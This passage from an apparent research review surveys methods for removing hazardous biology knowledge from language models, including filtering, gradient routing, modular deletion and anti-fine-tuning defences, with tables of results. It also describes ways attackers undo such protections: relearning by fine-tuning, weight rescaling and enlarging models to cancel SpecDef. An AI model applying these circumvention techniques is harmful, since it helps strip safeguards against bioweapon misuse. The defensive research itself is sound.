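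Labelling errors are therefore the main threat to both selectivity and robustness. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping even a few more labels at random made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can set it to discard more text and train a larger model on what remains, but the model will lose some of its other abilities. Large models may also learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. The labels in these studies came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and the developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to label its data.

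Training without the knowledge can also take a lot of extra compute. Filtering the data adds little if a developer is about to train a model anyway. But if someone discovers a new hazard after training, the developer has to train again or use a strong version of UNDO, which takes most of the compute of retraining. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones can add an unlearning step before distillation with little extra compute.

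The filtered models kept nearly all their general ability, and the measured losses were in areas close to the target. This is evidence against the idea that keeping a network ignorant of a subject must damage it broadly. It doesn't contradict the weak form of the tradeoff thesis, which concerns networks that developers train in the ordinary way and edit afterwards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and they suggest that a developer could train the missing dual-use material back into a separate copy for trusted users without starting again.

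## Can knowledge be kept separate during training and then cut out?

A developer that filters virology out of its training data has to train a second version for trusted users, and any virology the filter misses can still update every weight. Gradient routing is meant to ease both problems. The developer trains on all the data but directs the knowledge from chosen texts into a reserved set of weights, then deletes those weights before release.

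### Blocking part of the learning signal

To train a network, a computer runs each example forward to get a prediction, then works backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and altered the backward one. Let *v* be any number the network computes on the way to its prediction, and let *u* range over the later numbers that depend directly on *v*. The routed gradient of the loss *L* is

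$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks the learning signal at that connection, and the developer can choose different values for each piece of text. For a sentence about viral genomes, the developer might block the signal at every neuron in a layer except 80 reserved ones. Training on that sentence then changes the weights that feed those 80 neurons but not the weights that feed the rest of the layer.

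In their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues reserved 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then attacked it by training for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Training on two papers is a very weak attack, so this result is better evidence of separation than of robustness.

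### Why unlabelled text follows the labelled text

When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the biology loss still rose by almost as much (0.17), so the deletion had removed more than those words. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the activations. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

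They call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, training on labelled virology papers builds features for viruses in the reserved weights. Then, when the model trains on an unlabelled page about influenza, those features are active and already help to predict the text. This leaves little error to correct, so training does little to build the same features in the other weights. Absorption therefore requires the reserved weights to stay active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an older design in which each text runs through one subject's module and bypasses the others.

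Absorption matters because no developer can label everything. In a test on children's stories, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forest stories than filtering did whenever some of those stories were unlabeled. It also did more damage to the model's performance on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original method blocks signals partway through the backward pass, which also changes what earlier layers learn. SGTM calculates the whole gradient normally, then discards the part for unreserved weights.

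Every layer of the main model has 64 of its 4,096 MLP neurons set aside, along with one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Training treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as safe | Reserved weights switched off | All the others |
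| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The rest of the network learns from the safe text to work without the reserved weights, so setting those weights to zero after training reduces performance less.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The measure may understate leakage because any general damage from the deletion also worsens the model's Spanish.

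They also looked at which weights unlabelled text would change. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish text than the unreserved weights did, as the absorption account predicts. But the unreserved weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English text. If they learned little Spanish, the direction of the updates must matter too, and nobody has yet worked out how.

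### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the target for removal. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and environment (the strict filter). Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM on the same kind of data to vary entanglement.

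They converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have stopped after 62% of its training and done equally well. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps that brought the biology loss back to that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | General knowledge | Adjacent knowledge | Biology | Steps to relearn |
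|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% | 350 |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology that was removed. By the end of training, both were better than SGTM at general knowledge, and the weakly filtered model preserved far more adjacent knowledge than SGTM while resisting relearning almost as well. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the best tradeoff because it has the highest biology loss at any given loss on other subjects, but that comparison uses the filtered models at earlier points in their training.

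Absorption may explain part of SGTM's loss of adjacent knowledge. About 90% of the non-biology articles had no label in training, so some knowledge of medicine could have collected in the reserved weights and been removed with them. If so, absorption makes the edit less selective while protecting against missing labels.

The robustness result is stronger. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to recover the removed knowledge. That is a substantial attack, since all the biology articles in the training data came to about 137 million tokens. The strictly filtered model needed the same number of steps, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50, or 13 million tokens. Measured against the strict filter, SGTM's recovery ratio *R* is 1, the value expected of real removal.

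To rule out general weakness as the cause, Shilov and colleagues also attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general knowledge was about as poor as SGTM's. SGTM still took about as many steps as the weak filter. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

### One model with removable modules

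A company might want to remove a model's knowledge of cybersecurity for one customer and of virology for another. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes this possible with one training run. It adds small MLPs, called modules, beside the large core MLP in each layer. In the main experiment, the four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

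When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch of these papers, but the core learns from only half of the batches. On general text, the core usually runs alone, but one time in five a random module runs with it, so that the core learns to work with or without a module. To remove a subject, the company switches off or deletes that subject's module.

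Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio,

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where *s*(ℓ) is the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, reached the loss ℓ. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps and passed a virology loss of 2.3 at step 8,000. If GRAM has a virology loss of 2.3 with the virology module off, its ratio is 8,000/20,000, or 0.4. For a subject the company wants to keep, a ratio near 1 is good, and for a removed subject, lower is better. Even a filtered model scores above zero on removed subjects, because knowing English and general science helps it predict a virology paper.

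At 800 million weights, GRAM came close to filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. Turning the virology module back on restored virology to a ratio of about 0.98 without affecting general text. Filtering needed five training runs to cover the same five combinations of subjects. Roland and colleagues also compared models from 50 million to 5 billion weights that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, so its gap from an ordinary model on the removed subjects widened with size, as filtering's did. However, each method had only one run at 2 and 5 billion weights.

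### How small was the attack on GRAM?

To test robustness, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each 800-million-parameter model on about 0.5 million tokens from a removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, but the attack reversed most of the unlearning from MaxEnt, which edits the model after training.

Actual ratios are available for a smaller test, in which models with 26 million weights learned children's stories on various topics. After an even smaller attack, the ratio for removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 with MaxEnt, which means the MaxEnt models had recovered almost everything.

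Half a million tokens is only about 1.3% of what the 800-million-weight model had seen on each subject, and less than a hundredth of the biology text used in the attack on SGTM. An attacker could easily collect more. As the models and their training data grew, Roland and colleagues kept the attack at half a million tokens. For the 5-billion-weight model, that was only about 0.2% of the training text on each subject, so some of the apparent gain in robustness with size comes from the attack being relatively smaller.

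Roland and colleagues also tried an approach without routing. They trained a model on general text alone, froze its weights, and then added a LoRA adapter for each subject. At 800 million weights, this worked about as well as GRAM, although the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when half the training data had no labels. With all its modules removed, a 400-million-weight GRAM model had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The other two methods treated unlabelled virology as general text, so their shared weights learned it.

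### Can separation come late?

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate hazardous knowledge in existing models instead. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four steps:

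1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Use RMU to suppress what is left.

The table shows results for hazardous biology in a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life science left out.

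| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% | not reported |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% | 63.0% |

Deleting the copies removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. RMU caused the rest of the drop, but fine-tuning on harmless text seems to have completely undone RMU's effect, since the score returned almost exactly to its level before RMU. The same happened with another model, Intern-S2, but some of RMU's effect remained in Gemma 4.

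Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result of 42.8%, which they got by putting the copies back before fine-tuning, so that the copies would absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleting them again afterwards. A company can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so 63.0% is the relevant figure for fine-tuning after release. Even that figure is optimistic as an estimate of robustness to attack, because the fine-tuning text contained nothing hazardous.

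The part of the removal that lasted also did the most damage to adjacent subjects. On MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its average on all other subjects fell by less than three points. In Intern-S2, RMU alone left accuracy on the adjacent subjects at 85.8%, but the full method reduced it to 68.2%. The tradeoff thesis predicts this pattern for a network that has already learned everything together.

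Knowledge can therefore be separated late, but only partly. Removing randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its biology score, so the training had moved some of the knowledge into the copies. Much of it stayed in the original experts or in the components that Jin and colleagues had frozen, such as attention.

### Separating one article from another

A developer may need to remove a single document rather than a whole field such as virology or cybersecurity. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights so that developers could remove what it learned from any one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each MLP, every article uses 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. The article's title determines the selection, so nobody has to store a list of selections.

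Every active neuron can learn from the text, and nobody labels which facts are specific to an article. If a fact appears in only one article, training on other articles keeps disrupting the shared neurons before they can learn it. The article's own neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

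Ghosal and colleagues made the model forget an article by replacing the article's selection of neurons with that of the most similar other article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the target article and kept those also found elsewhere, much like a model retrained without it. This is unusually good selectivity among closely related facts. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, removed both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

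But switching neurons off only suppresses the article, since the weights still hold it. Anyone who downloaded the model could use the title to find the right neurons and switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could delete the neurons permanently, but each one is shared by about one article in 80, or roughly 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's neurons would barely affect the other articles, but deleting the neurons of 55 articles would destroy about half the pool.

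### How much entanglement comes from training?

Roland and colleagues show most directly that developers can control entanglement. Using the children's stories, they varied how often text on the removable topics could update the core. The table gives compute ratios for the highest and lowest frequencies.

| Batches that update the core | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
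|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The stories were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model learned them. When every batch could update the core, deleting a module removed little, and fine-tuning restored almost all of what was removed. When no batch could update the core, deletion removed more and fine-tuning restored less. The overlap that makes unlearning hard in an ordinary model therefore comes partly from letting all the data update the same weights. This supports the weak form of the tradeoff thesis.

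The table also shows that models with more sharing did better on both general stories and kept topics, because what they learned from one topic helped with others. SGTM has a similar tradeoff. With the strictest separation, the Wikipedia model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion, so it would have been useless to a trusted biologist. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30%, but its penalty after deletion was only 88%, less than with either filter.

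### From stories and Wikipedia to a real hazard

The models trained from scratch here had at most 5 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence for SGTM consists of losses, as it does for GRAM. We can't tell from a model's loss on virology papers whether it could help someone carry out a procedure. Both methods show encouraging results as models get larger, but nobody has tested whether the separation survives the instruction and safety training that commercial models get after pretraining.

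Most of the targets were also broad and easy to define, such as Spanish, biology or virology papers. A protocol for reconstructing a virus is a small part of virology and uses the same vocabulary as the rest. Through absorption, a module trained on hazardous papers might also pick up harmless virology, so deleting the module could remove both. GRAM's tests would probably not detect this, since they measure performance on general text as a whole and don't score general biology separately.

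Missing labels may also cause more trouble in practice than in experiments. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels without regard to content, so the unlabelled papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may have too little in common with the labelled text for the module to absorb them. A classifier can also cause the loss of useful knowledge by marking a harmless document, such as a vaccine paper, as hazardous. SGTM then trains only the reserved weights on that paper, and the developer later deletes what those weights learned.

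Better labels wouldn't settle what to do with knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Vaccine developers also need reverse genetics, for example. Ghosal and colleagues' method would tend to store it in the shared neurons, where it would survive the removal of the protocol. Deleting a module trained on all of virology would remove it for everyone, including vaccine developers. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm other capabilities entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the tradeoff more efficient.

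Roland and colleagues propose giving different users different modules, so that a vaccine laboratory could have a virology module that the public does not. A company can do this as long as it runs the model itself. If it publishes the weights, everyone gets the same version, and the company has to decide whether that version includes reverse genetics.

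## Does removing the information guarantee that relearning is slow?

Rosati and colleagues argued in October 2026 that however little information about the target a released model contains, that alone can't guarantee that relearning will take more than a single step. Their argument challenges a common assumption about filtering and gradient routing, which both try to leave a model with no such information. People usually assume that an attacker then has to teach the subject from scratch, which should take much longer than reviving something the weights still hold.

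### Turning information into a guarantee

Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For a sample *S* of harmful data and the weights Θ that a developer releases, it is the drop in uncertainty *H* about the sample once someone has seen the weights:

$$I(S;\Theta)=H(S)-H(S\mid\Theta).$$

Suppose a protocol uses one of two equally likely enzymes. If the weights reveal which one, they contain one bit of information about the protocol. They contain none if training used neither the protocol nor anything that depends on it.

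Complete filtering reduces this quantity to zero. Unlearning is usually meant to reduce a different quantity, the mutual information *I*(*Y*;*Z*) between the correct answers *Y* and the model's internal representation *Z*. When *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is zero, no classifier can predict the answers from the activations better than by guessing.

A guarantee would turn either quantity into a minimum recovery time,

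$$B(I)\le\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A),$$

where τ is the number of steps that attack *A* needs to bring the loss down to ε. *B* could be a rule such as "no information means at least 1,000 steps". To count as a guarantee, it would have to hold for every model with that amount of information.

### Two models that differ only in how fast they learn

If a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, outputs *abx* for an input *x*, setting both weights to 1 gives the same outputs as setting *a* to 10 and *b* to 0.1. An attacker wants the output for *x* = 1 to be 2 instead of 1, and takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.001. The output rises to about 1.002 if both weights start at 1, and to about 1.1 if they start at 10 and 0.1.

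The second model moves fifty times as far as the first. Yet both hold the same information, because anyone can convert one pair of weights into the other. Large networks can be rescaled in similar ways. A guarantee based on information must hold for every rescaled version of a model, so the guaranteed recovery time can't be longer than that of the version that recovers fastest.

An attacker with the slower model could compensate here by taking larger steps, but tuning the step size doesn't always remove the difference. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news stories into four topics, then made it unlearn two of them. In one run, a rescaling that left every output unchanged cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, even with the best of three learning rates for each version.

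The same pretrained model with no training on the news stories needed about 75 steps. The recovery ratio *R*, which compares an unlearned model with one that never learned the target, would be 3.7 before the rescaling and 0.3 after it. The comparison is rough because the untaught model was also much worse at the two topics that the unlearned model was supposed to keep. But *R* can't be trusted unless testers look for the version of each model that learns fastest.

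### No information, one step

The most extreme example has a single weight. The input *X* is either −1 or +1, the correct answer *Y* equals *X*, and the model outputs *aX*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input. Both kinds of information are zero, because the output is always the same and no harmful data influenced the weight. The attacker's loss is

$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

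which has a gradient of −1 at *a* = 0. One step of size 1 takes *a* to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. No rule that starts from zero information and covers this model can promise more than one step.

This refutes a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how long a model would take to learn a real subject. The attacker only has to teach the model that the answer matches the input, whereas a virology protocol contains many details that a model can't get from the question. Still, like the related knowledge that a developer wants to keep, *X* makes the missing information easy to learn.

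With a second weight, two models that both lack the information can respond very differently to the same attack. Let the output be *abX*. Starting from *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step again gives perfect answers. Starting from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The second model looks permanently safe by this test, but a small random change to its weights would let training start.

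An experiment with a real language model is less convincing as an example of removal. Rosati and colleagues attached a small trained network to a frozen model with 160 million weights and set one of the network's matrices to zero, which made its representation identical for every news story. At the fastest scaling, a single update on 64 stories was usually enough to sort at least 70% of other stories correctly into four topics. But the matrices on either side of the zeroed one had already been trained on the task and remained in place, so the weights still held information about the topics. This is closer to suppression than removal, and it shows that zero information in a representation is a poor test of whether knowledge has left the weights.

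### Does it matter when the model saw the harmful example?

Recovery time can also vary when the weights hold the same information about the harmful data. For example, a model could consist of one number, θ, which is also its output. θ starts at 0, and the model trains for ten steps on one example at a time, with a step size of 0.5. Nine harmless examples have the answer 0. The harmful example has an answer *Y* that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The loss is half the squared error, so each step moves θ halfway towards the current answer.

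If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5*Y*. If it comes first, the nine later steps each halve its effect, leaving about 0.001*Y*. The attacker then trains on the harmful example alone, also with a step size of 0.5, so each step divides the loss by four. The attack succeeds when the loss is at most 0.01.

| Harmful example | Information about *Y* | Loss at release | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
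|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen last | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.031 | **0.008** | – |
| Seen first | 1 bit | 0.499 | 0.125 | 0.031 | **0.008** |
| Never seen | none | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.031 | **0.008** |

In the first two cases, the sign of θ reveals *Y* exactly, so the stored information is the same, but recovery takes two steps in one case and three in the other. The model that saw the harmful example first takes as many steps as the model that never saw it, so the difference between them doesn't matter to someone who relies on gradient descent. It matters a lot to someone who can look at the weight, because the sign gives away the answer without any training.

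The example assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding could erase a number as small as 0.001. In tests on the 160-million-weight model, recovery also tended to be faster when a fixed block of training on a target task came later in the training sequence. Those tests didn't measure how much information the weights held.

### Retesting the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then returned to *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models had resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They applied a modification that changes how fast a model learns without changing its outputs. They trained each version for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs.

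| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the faster filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues say that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights represent the model, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance once testers account for this. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

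The narrower conclusion is much easier to defend. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures how well a model has memorised their answers. On the held-out questions, the change reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap amounts to six of the 100 questions, and the faster model's score had a standard deviation of five points across the three runs. This gap could be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to show that it is.

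The comparison also favours the filtered model, because it sets a fast version of that model against the original unfiltered model, which nobody tried to make faster. By the paper's own argument, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each.

WMDP itself adds some uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. The retest included the guessable questions they had excluded, and the unchanged filtered model scored 45.3%, no better than always choosing the longest answer. On the full set, O'Brien and colleagues measured 39.9% for the filtered model and 52.8% for the unfiltered one before any attack. Training on questions therefore seems to have raised the faster filtered model's score by about 14 points and the unfiltered model's by about seven, though some of both gains may come from learning how the answers are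 written. The retest also doesn't show how the change would affect a much longer attack with biology papers, like the original one.

There was already some reason to doubt the original estimate of 10,000 steps. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked the same filtered model at higher and lower learning rates, without otherwise changing the training method. At the highest rate, the model passed 60% on the biology questions after an average of 126 steps. TAR, the next slowest, took 66 steps and RMU took 23, although both were applied to a different model, Llama. Filtering still lasted about twice as long as TAR, but that advantage is far less reassuring than the original result.

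### Limiting the attack

Removal can change where an attack begins, but its length also depends on how much progress each step can make. Rosati and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the loss, gradient descent with step size η satisfies

$$L(\theta_t)-L^*\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big),$$

where *L*\* is the lowest possible loss and μ reflects how well the available weight changes match the changes that the attacker needs. If ημ is 0.01, the excess loss at least halves every 69 steps. This guarantees that the attacker will succeed within a certain time. A developer needs the reverse, a limit on progress that holds at every step of every permitted attack.

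A limit on relearning speed holds only for the attacks it covers, including any changes the attacker may make to the weights before training. Removal alone can't provide such a limit, since even a model trained on perfectly filtered data can learn the subject afresh. To make relearning take longer than it would in the filtered model, a developer has to change how the model learns.

### Making all training slow

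In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues did this without changing what the model does. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the steps must be for gradient descent to stay stable. If the largest curvature is *L*, the step size generally has to stay below 2/*L*. An attacker can take steps of size 1 when the curvature is 1, but steps of that size would wreck the model if the curvature were a million. Steps small enough to be safe might then have almost no effect because of rounding.

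Their method, SpecDef, increases the curvature by multiplying the strongest directions in a few weight matrices by a large number, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Preparing a model with 20 billion weights takes under 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed scores on four general tests by at most one point. In relearning attacks on a version that had unlearned hazardous biology, a multiplier of 10,000 made the model collapse within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried.

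By the usual measures, SpecDef provides robust protection with almost no disruption. Its drawback appears only when someone tries to train the model further, because it obstructs training on all data, including harmless data. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune the model on its own records would have the same difficulty as an attacker. SpecDef can keep people from accidentally undoing safeguards when they fine-tune the model, but only by also preventing the useful fine-tuning they were trying to do.

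Controlling the speed of learning doesn't stop an informed attacker either. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce a multiplier *M* to its *k*th root by making the model about *k* times larger. With *k* = 3, a multiplier of a million falls to 100. In a test on a small model, undoing the weakest of three settings required about four times as many weights, and undoing the strongest required about ten times as many. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would hardly deter an attacker with serious resources. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of learning can't provide a security guarantee for published weights, and that this applies to a broad class of such methods.

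### Slowing only harmful training

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tried to slow harmful training while leaving other training alone. Their method, BECON, also makes curvature more uneven, but only for the loss on harmful data. In addition, it puts the model on a plateau, where that loss hardly changes in response to a small step. It does so by penalising the improvement that one step of length ρ would bring an attacker, which is approximately

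$$L_H(\theta)-L_H(\theta_{\text{step}})\approx\rho\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|.$$

*L_H* is the loss on harmful data. If its gradient is small, the first steps of an attack are nearly useless, even if the model is far from having learned the harmful material.

Adding BECON to NPO slowed relearning after hazardous biology was unlearned from Zephyr-7B. After three passes of relearning, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 26% to 51% with NPO alone, but stayed at about 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. NPO usually leaves knowledge in the weights, so this may be a case where suppressed knowledge is slow to relearn, at least under a small attack.

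Longer attacks worked better. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers. After five passes, 1% of its responses were harmful, compared with 43% for TAR. The rate rose to 27% after 20 passes and 53% after 100, close to TAR's 55%. Raising the learning rate fivefold in the five-pass attack increased the rate from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it.

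Harmless fine-tuning still mostly worked on the Llama 2 model. With the protection, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost unchanged for judging film reviews, rose from 84.1% to 88.5% for sorting news, and fell from 18.2% to 16.0% for maths problems. The protection also lowered the model's scores on two tests of general ability by about four points before any fine-tuning.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a gate meant to block the learning signal from harmful examples and let the rest through. During continued harmless training, the gate passed at least 95% of safe examples in five of six combinations of model and harmful dataset. In the sixth, it passed more than 75%, so it could still block up to a quarter of a user's safe training data. The protection fails once harmful examples start getting past the gate, and an attacker with the weights could presumably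 try to remove the gate.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that maximizes the time relearning takes to converge. It reports long delays in image classifiers with little loss of performance. The measured delay depends on the step size of the simulated attack, so, like other robustness scores, it may not hold if an attacker chooses a different step size.

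None of these tests measures whether a model can learn vaccine science while resisting a closely related virology protocol. Film reviews, news and maths are easy to separate from hazardous biology. If fine-tuning on vaccine papers changes many of the same weights in the same directions as fine-tuning on the protocol, a defence that blocks one will tend to block the other. Such a defence would make it harder for the model to learn related knowledge, even if it left existing knowledge intact. A defence that allows fine-tuning on vaccine papers may let an attacker train on them first and then move to the protocol.
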